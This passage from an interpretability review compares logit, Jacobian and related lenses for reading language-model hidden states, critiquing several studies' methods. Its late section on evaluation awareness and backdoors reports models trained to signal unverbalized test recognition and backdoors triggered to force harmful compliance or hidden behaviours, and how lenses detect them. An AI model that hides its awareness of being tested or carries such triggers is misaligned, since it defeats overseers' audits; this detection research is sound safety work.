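where $F_{k,t'}$ is the update that layer $k$ adds at position $t'$. The logit lens keeps only the identity matrix $I$. The second part estimates how the later layers respond to the state.

Including later positions matters because a model often retrieves information before using it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model already retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", although that word is unlikely to come next. A derivative that includes later positions can detect this retrieval, while the logit lens decodes the state as a prediction of the next token.

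Averaging also determines which directions the lens can find. If a direction promotes a token in half of all contexts and suppresses it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero, even if the model uses it strongly. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) relates the lens's directions to the size of a feature's effect and to how consistent that effect is across contexts and across distances between positions. The paper compares its predictions with measurements on a transformer and on a Bayes filter, a calculation that infers hidden causes from a sequence of observations.

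### Comparisons with the older lenses

The Jacobian lens came first in the test of intermediate concepts, where the tuned lens came last. The review attributes most of its lead over the logit lens to including later positions in the derivative. When Gurnee and colleagues restricted the derivative to a single position, the Jacobian lens was only slightly better than the logit lens. They report that this version still gave clearer readouts in earlier layers. The test may miss that advantage because a concept often persists into layers where the logit lens can detect it.

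The number of prompts mattered less. Ten worked almost as well as 1,000, and even one gave usable results. This makes the lens practical to fit on very large models. The review's author and two students fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight GPUs.

Interventions provide stronger evidence than word lists. On prompts such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", Gurnee and colleagues swapped the state's components along two tokens' lens directions. In the middle layers, swapping the intermediate country (France in this example) changed the answer more effectively than swapping the answer (Paris). This is hard to explain if the direction for "France" works only because it resembles the one for "Paris". In the review's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, however, the two swaps were about equally effective on some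 prompts.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens's readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. In the last few layers, they switch from intermediate concepts to the next token. The lens also has one direction per vocabulary token, so a concept that takes several tokens to write has no direction of its own.

### A causal map and a predictive fit

A regression and an average derivative both approximate the later layers by one matrix, but they treat the rest of the text differently. Let $h$ be the state under study, $c$ the states at all other positions in the same layer, and $y = g(h,c)$ a final state. If $h$ and $c$ jointly follow a normal distribution, the slope of the best linear prediction of $y$ from $h$ alone is

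$$W^* = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial g}{\partial h}\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial g}{\partial c}\Big]\,\Sigma_{ch}\,\Sigma_{hh}^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_{hh}$ is the covariance of $h$ and $\Sigma_{ch}$ the covariance between $c$ and $h$. The first term is the average derivative. The second contains the influence of the other positions, to the extent that $h$ predicts their states. A regression therefore adds information that merely tends to accompany $h$, while a derivative holds the other positions fixed. (The tuned lens minimizes KL divergence instead of squared error, but it can use the same correlations.)

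The review gives a different explanation. It argues that a regression captures associations that the later layers compute, while a tiny change to the state does not trigger further computation. This is too simple, because an average of tiny responses can still reproduce the regression. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the average future final state as a function $f$ of $h$ alone, which removes the second term. For normally distributed states,

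$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1} = W^*,$$

however nonlinear $f$ is. This follows from a 1981 result by the statistician Charles Stein. An average derivative can thus include a shortcut to a later answer if a small change in the state moves that answer consistently across contexts.

### Outlier coordinates and the best linear readout

Hidden states with massive activations are far from normally distributed. For other distributions, let $p$ be the density of the states and $\Sigma$ their covariance. Yan and colleagues derive the exact gap between the two slopes:

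$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h)-\mathbb{E}f(h))\,r(h)^\top\big], \qquad r(h) = \nabla\log p(h) + \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu).$$

The vector $r(h)$ is zero everywhere only for a normal distribution.

A made-up coordinate shows how large the gap can get. Its ordinary part $x$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and at 1% of positions an early layer adds a spike of 100. The last layers remove the spike exactly, so the final value is always $x$. The average derivative is 1, because a small change in $x$ passes through unchanged at every position. But the spikes raise the variance to 100, so the regression slope is only 0.01. For $x = 1.5$, the two maps give:

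| Position | State | True final value | Average derivative | Regression with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.005 |
| With spike | 101.5 | 1.5 | 101.5 | 1.005 |

The average derivative preserves the coordinate at ordinary positions but also keeps the spike, which would inflate the scale and flatten the readout. The regression nearly removes the spike but also shrinks the coordinate everywhere else.

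A real first token should behave similarly. The layer that cancels its spike normalizes its input first, so a slightly larger spike barely changes what the layer adds to the residual stream. The derivative therefore misses most of the cancellation. Excluding the first 16 positions from the fit keeps these states from affecting it, but does not make the lens suitable for reading them.

Even the best linear map cannot reproduce a curved function. Yan and colleagues measured this nonlinear error and the gap between the slopes in Qwen3-8B. Both shrank toward the output, which they offer as an explanation for the poor early readouts. They estimate the total error by adding the squared nonlinear error to the sum of squared entries of $\Delta = W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f]$. With the means matched, the exact total is

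$$\epsilon_{\text{lin}}^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Delta\,\Sigma\,\Delta^\top).$$

The two agree only if all coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. With outlier coordinates, a small error in one column of the matrix can contribute more than the errors in all the other columns.

### What the final normalization still distorts

The lens averages derivatives of hidden states, although its purpose is to find effects on tokens. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *REVEAL* that averaging derivatives of the logits would give a different result. For RMSNorm, the chain rule gives

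$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_\ell} = W_U\,\frac{\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)}{s(h_L)}\Big(I - \frac{h_L h_L^\top}{\|h_L\|^2}\Big)\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}.$$

The scale and the matrix in brackets depend on the context. The bracketed matrix removes any change that only lengthens the final state. The Jacobian lens averages only the last factor, so contexts with a large final scale get too much weight in the average relative to their effect on the logits.

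This can change the ranking of tokens. Suppose a direction raises token A's raw score by 1 in one context, where the scale is 1, and token B's by 2 in another, where the scale is 10. Averaged over the two contexts, the raw effects are 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so B ranks first. The average effects on the logits, ignoring the bracket, are 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, so A ranks first.

The final gain and scale then act on $J_\ell h_\ell$. With RMSNorm, the scale again changes the tokens' probabilities but not their order. $J_\ell h_\ell$ may also differ in length and direction from any real final state. Du and colleagues use only the order and do not treat the scores as calibrated probabilities.

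The gain matters most when researchers turn the lens into directions for tokens. Gurnee and colleagues define these as the rows of $W_U J_\ell$, which omit the gain unless the software has already folded it into the unembedding. The directions that match the readout are the rows of

$$W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,J_\ell.$$

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) include the gain when they construct directions for doubt and certainty, but Wang and Reid leave it out of their coordinate exchanges. Two interventions on a word's "lens direction" can therefore change the state in different directions.

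The lens also has no offset. A linear approximation around the layer mean would be

$$m_L + J_\ell(h_\ell - m_\ell),$$

but the lens uses $J_\ell h_\ell$ alone. The layer's shared vector therefore still adds the same token scores at every position, after $J_\ell$ has changed them. Wang and Reid warn, in addition, that a few coordinates can dominate the fitted Jacobian. As a control, they set a row of the matrix to zero when constructing directions for interventions.

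### Measurements that depend on a layer's scale

The size of a Jacobian is not a reliable measure of influence. Mazaheri (2026) shows why in *Gathered, Not Admitted*. For any positive numbers $a_\ell$, another network can compute the same function with the residual stream $\tilde h_\ell = a_\ell h_\ell$. In a pre-norm model, one can write it as

$$\tilde h_\ell = \frac{a_\ell}{a_{\ell-1}}\,\tilde h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell\,F_\ell(\tilde h_{\ell-1}).$$

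Each layer normalizes its input, so $F_\ell$ gives the same result for $\tilde h_{\ell-1}$ as for $h_{\ell-1}$. The Jacobian does change:

$$\tilde J_\ell = \frac{a_L}{a_\ell}\,J_\ell, \qquad \tilde J_\ell\,\tilde h_\ell = a_L\,J_\ell h_\ell.$$

The final normalization removes the factor $a_L$, so the readout stays the same. But someone who compared the size of $J_\ell$ across layers could get any depth profile by choosing the numbers $a_\ell$. (An ordinary transformer does not multiply its residual stream by a factor between layers, so the rewritten network has a slightly different architecture.)

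By this argument, differences in singular values or matrix lengths across layers are not evidence about the computation. This affects one finding by Yan and colleagues, who define the energy between two positions as the squared size of their Jacobian and report that total energy falls with depth. The residual stream usually grows with depth, so a change of fixed length becomes relatively smaller, and falling energy need not mean that later states matter less. Their other finding, that a few pairs of positions account for most of a layer's energy, is unaffected because rescaling multiplies the energy of every pair in a layer by the same factor.

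Mazaheri therefore measures only normalized readouts, but the results still depend on the measure used. Percentile rank barely separates the highest-ranked tokens. In a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, the percentile ranks of the 1st and 25th tokens differ by 0.0001. In Qwen3.6-27B, a task's effect on a concept's visibility peaked at layer 26 when measured by percentile rank and at layer 41 when measured by log rank.

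Du and colleagues' results show the same problem. They replayed recorded responses of a stronger model through GPT-OSS-20B and, at the position just before each response began, ranked the tokens in that response. In the early layers, these tokens had an average percentile of 0.71, well above the 0.5 expected from a random order, but only 0.0245% of them were in the top 50. That is about the share expected by chance from a vocabulary of roughly 200,000 tokens.

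### Tests on GPT-2 and other models

A small independent replication on GPT-2 got the opposite result from Gurnee and colleagues. It compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 held-out prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers before the last. In GPT-2 Medium, the Jacobian lens did better at one of 23 layers, with a median rank of 221 against 220. Refitting the Jacobian lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 hardly changed the result for GPT-2 Small.

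The Jacobian lens is not meant to predict the next token, so its worse result on this test does not contradict its success with intermediate concepts. A second test provides stronger evidence against it. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the lens also did worse on each of the next five tokens of the text, by 8 to 9 nats. But this measure depends on how confident the predictions are as well as how the lens ranks the tokens.

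Part of the logit lens's advantage in early layers came from the normalization bias, which favors common tokens. The scores that the bias gives to tokens had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. Removing these scores worsened the median rank in the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. The logit lens still did better at every layer.

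Unusual states at the start of the text also harmed the fit. The early layers' median ranks averaged 8,320 when the fit included every position, 1,937 when it skipped the first 16 and 408 when it skipped the first 32. Even the best of these settings did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

Another version kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries. It seemed to win at 7 of 11 layers, but its top tokens were all commas, spaces and similar filler, with only nine distinct tokens across the 60 prompts. The entries it kept belonged to two of GPT-2's known outlier coordinates. Those coordinates contribute little to the logits after the final gain, so the bias probably determined most of the ranking. A lens whose output barely depends on the text can therefore score well if the correct answers are often common words.

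The replication is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens in general. It covers only two models, with at most 355 million parameters, from a family on which the logit lens works unusually well. It did not test intermediate concepts, and models this small may not compute many of the concepts in the original tests. It still shows that replacing the identity with an average derivative can make a readout worse, and that a good rank does not prove that a lens's readout reflects anything specific to the text.

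Replications on newer models are more favourable, though few compare the lenses as directly. The review's team fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts and reproduced several of the original experiments. They also found Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" in the lens's readouts of ambiguous sentences. Steering against these tokens made the model worse at resolving the ambiguity, but the team calls this result preliminary. The online tutorial *The Jacobian lens* demonstrates the method on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model little more than twice the size of GPT-2 Medium, and presents the model's middle layers as readable.

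Wang and Reid tested Mamba models, which carry information from token to token in a separate recurrent state. In Mamba-2, a Jacobian lens on that state found intermediate concepts better than one on the residual stream in all six sets of tasks. For the order of arithmetic operations, the recurrent-state lens scored 0.795 and the residual-stream lens scored 0.460, where 1 is perfect. A concept missing from a residual-stream readout can therefore be present elsewhere in such a model.

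### Averaging over fewer positions

Most variants change which derivatives enter the average. Yan and colleagues kept only the pairs of positions with the most energy and refitted the lens for Qwen3-8B on 200 examples. The table counts the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens, averaged over six tasks:

| Pairs of positions in the fit | Readouts with the concept |
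|---|---|
| All | 18.71 |
| Top 20% by energy | 22.14 |
| Top 10% | 22.00 |
| Top 1% | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 17.07 |
| Different positions only | 15.02 |

Moderate filtering helped, but keeping only the top 1% did not. The lens restricted to the same position lost less than 10% of the readouts, which suggests a smaller role for later positions than the review does. However, the two tests differ, because this one counts every readout with the concept, so a lens scores higher if it shows the same concept in many layers.

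### R-lens and J++-lens

The R-lens changes the derivatives themselves. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* starts from the suspicion that errors accumulate as the backward pass goes through many layers. It changes three rules in that pass, while the model's forward computation stays the same:

- In the normalizations on the residual stream, it treats the scale as a constant.
- In the function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, it treats $\sigma(z)$ as a constant factor.
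- Where a gated MLP multiplies two branches, it halves the derivative through each.

The first rule is the frozen scale of direct logit attribution. For RMSNorm, it replaces

$$\frac{\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)}{s(h)}\Big(I - \frac{hh^\top}{\|h\|^2}\Big) \quad\text{with}\quad \frac{\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)}{s(h)}.$$

The difference matters because a lens multiplies its matrix by a whole state, not by a small change. The true derivative times $h$ is zero, since lengthening $h$ does not change the normalized state, while the frozen version times $h$ gives the complete normalized state. The halving rule has a similar purpose, because for a product of two linear functions, the ordinary derivative times the input is twice the output. These identities suggest why the changed rules could give better readouts, but they hold for a state's own derivative and apply only loosely to an average over other contexts.

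The R-lens found intermediate concepts more often than the Jacobian lens in every model tested except the smallest model of each of two types. The advantage was largest in the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" at layer 2, and the Jacobian lens showed it at layer 14. The R-lens also produced far fewer unrelated fragments in early layers.

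The post concludes that early layers contain readable concepts and that the Jacobian lens misses them. Word lists alone would not establish this, because the changed rules no longer give the model's true derivative. The post therefore also reports a test on 30 questions in which each lens's directions for intermediate concepts were removed from the models as they ran. Removing the R-lens directions lowered accuracy much more than removing the other two lenses' directions in nearly all models. The exceptions were two smaller models when the test covered only the first half of the layers, where the claim matters most.

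The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, uses similar backward rules and also divides the positions into groups. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes it, the method sorts each layer's states into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately in each. It then combines the eight averages:

$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}.$$

The weights $w_{\ell,i}$ are fitted on tasks with known intermediate steps, such as a question about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood. A cluster with incoherent readouts gets a small or negative weight. The result is again one matrix per layer, but with negative weights it is no longer an average effect. It also depends on labelled examples, so good performance on similar tasks is partly a result of the fitting.

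A test on hidden behaviours avoids that overlap. The same paper fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to bring up whales whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger. It then decoded the main directions of the weight changes with each lens and looked for words about whales:

| Lens | Best rank, all layers combined | Median rank over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 28 | 48 |
| Jacobian lens | 43 | 7 |
| J++-lens | 1 | 2.5 |

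The Jacobian lens improved the readout at the typical layer but not the combined list, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The J++-lens largely avoided this and beat the logit lens in all 12 experimental settings. Neither lens was consistently better than the logit lens at decoding differences between hidden states instead of weights.

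## How far published findings depend on the readout

Many papers that use a lens give few details about the final normalization. In their survey of interpretability methods, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave normalization out of their equations and remark that studies of this kind often do. Readers have to work out whether a finding depends on the normalization. If a study uses only token ranks and the model has RMSNorm without a bias, dividing by the scale cannot affect the result, but the gain and a layer's offset can. Probabilities, entropies and KL divergences depend on all three.

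### Function vectors

A function vector is a direction that makes a model carry out a task. Nadaf built such vectors from prompts with five worked examples each, such as countries paired with their capitals. He averaged the last token's state over 15 of these prompts and subtracted the average over the same questions without examples. Adding the result to the residual stream should make the model answer as if it had seen the examples. Nadaf expected the logit lens to miss the answer wherever this steering failed.

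He tested 12 tasks on six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Steering succeeded if its accuracy was above 10%. The lens succeeded if, at its best layer, the correct token was among the top ten for more than 10% of the questions. The 72 combinations of task and model came out as follows:

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
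| Lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Lens fails | 10 | 1 |

All six models use RMSNorm and the measure is a rank, so the scale did not affect the results. The diagonal tuned lens, which corrects each coordinate's mean and spread, recovered the answer in one of 14 cases, raising the lens's accuracy from 4.7% to 12.8%. In the other 13, accuracy fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points. At least one of the additional cases is a sentiment task that the main count scores by a different method. Wrong means and spreads therefore explain few of the failures.

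However, the lens results come from runs without the function vector, unlike the steering results. Without the vector, the base Llama model gives the right capital for only 8% of countries. The lens's best result on capitals, 5.6%, comes from the last layer, where it must reproduce the model's output. That figure reflects the model's poor unsteered answers, so correcting the lens should not raise it.

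Nadaf also applied the lens to steered states. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering raised the share of questions with the correct object colour among the lens's top ten tokens from 1.2% to 91.8%. In the base Llama model, the correct capital was among the top ten for at most 7.8% of questions, although steering made the model produce the right capital 88% of the time with the best prompt template. Nadaf concludes that Llama reaches the answer through pathways that the lens cannot detect.

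At the last layer, though, a correct lens must predict the token the model is about to produce. A difference in scoring may explain the conflict. Steering counts as correct if the answer occurs anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens counts as correct only if it predicts the answer's first token at the next position. If the model starts with a line break or an article, the answer can count only for steering.

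The mismatch is worse for the task of naming a word's first letter, which has the study's largest gap (96% for steering and 4.7% for the lens in the instruction-tuned Llama model). The lens score counts only the bare letter, without the leading space that Llama's tokens usually include mid-sentence. The steering score accepts the letter anywhere in three generated tokens, so even a model that repeated the input word could pass.

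As a further test, Nadaf trained a two-layer network on the unsteered states to predict the answer, and a control network on the same states with the answers shuffled among the questions. The table gives top-ten accuracy for the lens and the networks, and steering accuracy with the best template:

| Model and task | Logit lens | Network | Control | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, capitals | 5.6% | 39.6% | 12.5% | 88% |
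| Llama base, categories | 2.3% | 44.1% | 18.4% | 40% |
| Llama base, first letters | 0.0% | 33.1% | 30.9% | 46% |
| Llama base, colours | 2.4% | 82.4% | 88.2% | 48% |
| Llama instruct, first letters | 4.7% | 49.3% | 30.9% | 96% |
| Gemma instruct, first letters | 8.1% | 91.2% | 34.6% | 100% |
| Gemma instruct, colours | 5.9% | 88.2% | 93.4% | 90% |
| Mistral instruct, capitals | 5.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% | 54% |
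| Mistral instruct, colours | 7.1% | 88.2% | 98.5% | 88% |
| Mistral instruct, synonyms | 9.1% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 44% |

In five cases the network clearly beat its control, so the states contained information about the answer. Nadaf calls this information nonlinearly encoded, but he tried neither a linear probe nor a lens with a full matrix, and a rotation between layers could produce the same result. He describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder, but the test can't show that for the three colour tasks. These tasks have only about eight colours, so a network can include all of them in its top ten whatever the state contains.

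When projected onto the vocabulary, even function vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy promoted fragments such as "deo" and "aber". A vector can change an answer without pointing toward that answer's token, because later layers still process the vector.

### Counting

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) asked models how many times a passage mentions an animal. In Qwen3-8B, Garcia averaged the states at the tokens that mention the animal and trained a linear probe that predicted the count with $R^2 = 0.997$. A logit lens with the model's final RMSNorm ranked the correct number first among 1 to 20 for at most 23.4% of 500 prompts. At the last token of the prompt, the lens was most accurate at layer 26, where it was right 41.6% of the time, while the model's own output was right 38.6% of the time.

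This gap does not show that the normalization caused the lens's errors. $R^2$ and accuracy are different measures, and the probe was trained on labelled counts while the lens had no training. The 23.4% comes from an averaged state that never occurs in the model. In the middle of a passage, the model also has to predict the next word, not the total. At the last token, the lens did slightly better than the model, so most of the failure there comes from the model itself. Some errors may come from the vocabulary, since one prompt in six has the answer 12 and Garcia's later tests use only 1 to 9, which are single tokens.

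Garcia's explanation is that the direction encoding the count is almost perpendicular to the digits' rows in the output matrix. The average absolute cosine was 0.016, compared with 0.013 for random directions. But this comparison apparently uses the raw rows, whereas the readout multiplies them by the gain. The choice between two digits also depends on the difference between their rows. The digit rows have an average cosine similarity of 0.735 with one another, so a cosine with a single row mostly measures what the digits have in common.

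The result also depends on how one finds the count's direction. The cosine was 0.038 when the direction was the difference between the average states for different counts, and 0.040 when it came from principal components. Both values are about three times the random value, although Garcia presents them as near random. They are still well below the roughly 0.10 for features that the model does express in its output.

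Garcia's interventions are better evidence about the cause. Garcia trained small additions to two matrices in each attention layer and left the final normalization and output matrix unchanged. After training on counting prompts, the model gave the right number in 94.5 to 97% of its unconstrained answers, up from 7.2%. The original normalization and output matrix can therefore express a count when the earlier layers supply it in a suitable form.

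Multiplying the digits' output rows by 3, without any training, raised accuracy over the full vocabulary from 0% to 26.5%. This is about the same as the model's original accuracy when its choices were limited to digits (26.8%). The scaling helped digits outrank other tokens without helping the model choose the right digit.

Some of Garcia's other lens results seem to fail the last-layer test. For single-digit additions, the unmodified model ranked the correct digit first in the whole vocabulary on 88.7% of prompts, but the lens at the final layer gave it a rank of 21,186. Garcia suggests this happened because many tokens had similar logits, but a correct lens at that layer would rank tokens as the model does. Unless the two sets of prompts differed greatly, the program probably omitted the normalization, applied it twice or read a different layer. The same doubt applies to the reported improvement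 in median rank on counting prompts, from about 56,000 to 1.

### Emotion vectors in Gemma 2

Most of Hollowell's findings about emotion vectors in Gemma-2-27B do not involve a lens, so the choice of readout does not affect them. For example, the main direction of variation among the vectors correlates at 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, up from 0.68 before Hollowell removed the strongest directions of emotionally neutral text from the vectors.

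The token lists do depend on the readout. They contain only ranks, and as an earlier section explained, the final normalization can reorder them only through its gain. For the vectors from layer 31, the two readouts compare as follows:

| Emotion | Top tokens of the raw projection | After the final normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | anger, Anger, rage, angrily | Still fitting |
| Calm | curious, satisfied, mindful, enjoy | Arguably better |
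| Guilty | guilt, carteles, irée, etl | "guilt" no longer in the top five |
| Sad | loneliness, depression, sadness | Mostly fragments |
| Afraid | panic, paranoia, Panic | Unrelated fragments first |

Hollowell blames the large gains, but another of his observations fits the alternative explanation, a mismatch between layers. The raw projection gave cleaner lists for vectors from a later layer, where "tenderness" came first for loving and "sadness" for sad. The projection was the same, so the later vectors must have been closer to the form that the output matrix normally takes as input.

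The sudden improvement in readability at layer 23, described earlier, was measured with the normalized readout, and the raw projection could place it at a different layer. The similarities among the vectors provide independent support, because they do not depend on any lens and change most between layers 21 and 22. An emotion word's frequency explained only about 2 to 7% of the variation in when it became readable.

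### Do multilingual models work in English?

The claim that multilingual models work internally in English goes back to Wendler and colleagues (2024), who studied Llama 2. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) summarizes their result as showing that Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, relies on English for its intermediate processing. Later research on LLM-jp, a model family trained on Japanese and English, found a tendency toward Japanese.

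An untrained lens has an advantage for this question because a tuned lens learns to imitate the final output. On a prompt that requires a Chinese answer, a tuned lens could show Chinese tokens early and hide an English intermediate step. The comparison by He and colleagues suggests that a lens fitted only on English text may cause the opposite error, showing English tokens whatever language the model is working in.

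The logit lens avoids both problems but still applies the final gain and includes the layer's offset. If these favour common tokens, the lens will tend to rank English tokens highly for a model trained mostly on English, whatever the prompt. An English top token is therefore weak evidence. A stricter test would ask for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur" and check whether "flower" ranks higher than it does when other French words replace "fleur" in the prompt. An offset shared by all the prompts would largely cancel in that comparison.

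*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* applies the logit lens to Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and LLM-jp-3 and measures how stable the internal language is. A program classifies the tokens in the second half of the layers as English, Japanese or Chinese. Let $P_{\ell,v}$ be the probability of language $v$ at layer $\ell$, and $D_\ell$ the KL divergence between the readouts of layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$. The score for $v$ is

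$$\mathrm{Score}(v) = \frac{\sum_\ell (P_{\ell,v}+P_{\ell+1,v})\,D_\ell}{\sum_\ell (P_{\ell,v}+P_{\ell+1,v})},$$

where the sums include only layers after which another language is the most likely one. The model's score is the lowest value for any language, and a low score is supposed to mean a stable internal language.

This score depends directly on the confidence of the readouts. If a large scale made every readout almost uniform, every $D_\ell$ would be near zero and the score near perfect, whichever languages the top tokens belonged to. On questions about geography and culture, Gemma 3 scored 0.01 to 0.03 and Qwen2.5 scored 0.08 to 0.10. Gemma 3's lower scores could come from steadier processing or from flatter readouts.

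The study's hypothesis was that models with a stable internal language would answer better. On the culture questions, the correlation between score and accuracy ranged from −0.97 to 0.98, and the study concludes that stability is not always necessary. Each correlation is based on five points, and Gemma 3's scores barely differ, so these data provide little evidence either way about the role of the internal language.

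### Evaluation awareness and backdoors

Safety auditors want to know when a model recognizes that it is being tested, even if it doesn't say so. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to label its answers with the sign § whenever it recognizes a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. When the system prompt identified the model as one that uses the sign, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, but in only 5.0% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. Adding a statement that the conversation was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%.

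Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from earlier hidden states, using 22 readouts of a Jacobian lens, ten linear probes and a model trained to answer questions about hidden states. They fitted all of these on the original Qwen model, and none predicted the sign reliably.

Each lens readout is the log-probability of a group of words about evaluation or deployment, averaged over layers 24 to 58. Some versions subtract the value for control words, or subtract the deployment value from the evaluation value. The scale still divides the difference between two logits, so subtraction does not remove it. Donnelly and colleagues measured how often a response with the sign scored higher than one without it. A token preference that is the same in every readout cannot change which response scores higher, but a scale that varies between prompts can. They describe the control words but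 no correction for scale or outlier coordinates.

The final normalization is still unlikely to be the main cause, because the linear probes also failed, and they don't use it or the output matrix. Perhaps the additional training shifted the relevant directions, so they no longer matched the ones the methods had learned. The sign may also reflect obvious features of exam questions more than a general concept of being tested.

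Lenses did better at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compared backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B with the original model. When it decoded the weight differences with the J++-lens, a word for the hidden behaviour was among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The scale did not affect this result, which depends only on how the tokens rank. The paper fitted the Jacobian lens used for comparison by the reference procedure and left out the attention sinks at the start of each text.

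The most useful control was a second model fine-tuned on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. By comparing results with this control, the researchers found that two apparent detections were false. For one backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, the lens showed refusal words that could have seemed related. In another test, the trigger also ranked high in the control, so the ranking showed only that fine-tuning had made the model respond to that text.

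The scoring also assumes that the researcher knows which word to look for, but a real auditor would have to notice it in the list. The study found that no single method resisted all attempts to hide a backdoor.

### Checks for lens readouts

The cases above suggest five checks:

1. Reproduce the model's output at the last layer, using the prompts of the main experiment and the exact tokens that the model produces, including any leading space. This check would reveal why Garcia's lens ranked correct sums so low, and whether Nadaf's scoring missed answers that the steered Llama model gave.

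2. Compare the readout with baselines that contain no information about the text, such as token frequencies, the layer's mean state and random vectors of the same length. Hollowell looked for the tokens in ordinary text that activate each emotion vector most strongly, and 51.5% of them were numerals, punctuation or other tokens without emotional content. That looks like a failure until one compares it with random directions, for which the share was 66.0%.

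3. Report early positions separately. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's largest massive activation would still leave a value hundreds of times the usual size in an average over 20 positions. Nadaf read only the last token and Hollowell averaged from the 50th token on, so spikes at the first token are unlikely to explain their results.

4. Print the top tokens and their ranks alongside any summary score. In the GPT-2 test of the Jacobian lens, one version scored well although its top tokens were all filler. If an effect appears in probabilities or entropy but not in ranks, the scale is a likely cause.

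5. Intervene on the direction that the lens associates with a token, at the layer where it appears. Remove the direction or exchange it for another token's, let the later layers run, and recompute the scale, since freezing it can hide part of the effect. A random direction of the same length shows how much any disturbance of that size would change the output. If the output changes no more than it does with the random direction, the token's appearance in the readout is not evidence that the model uses it.
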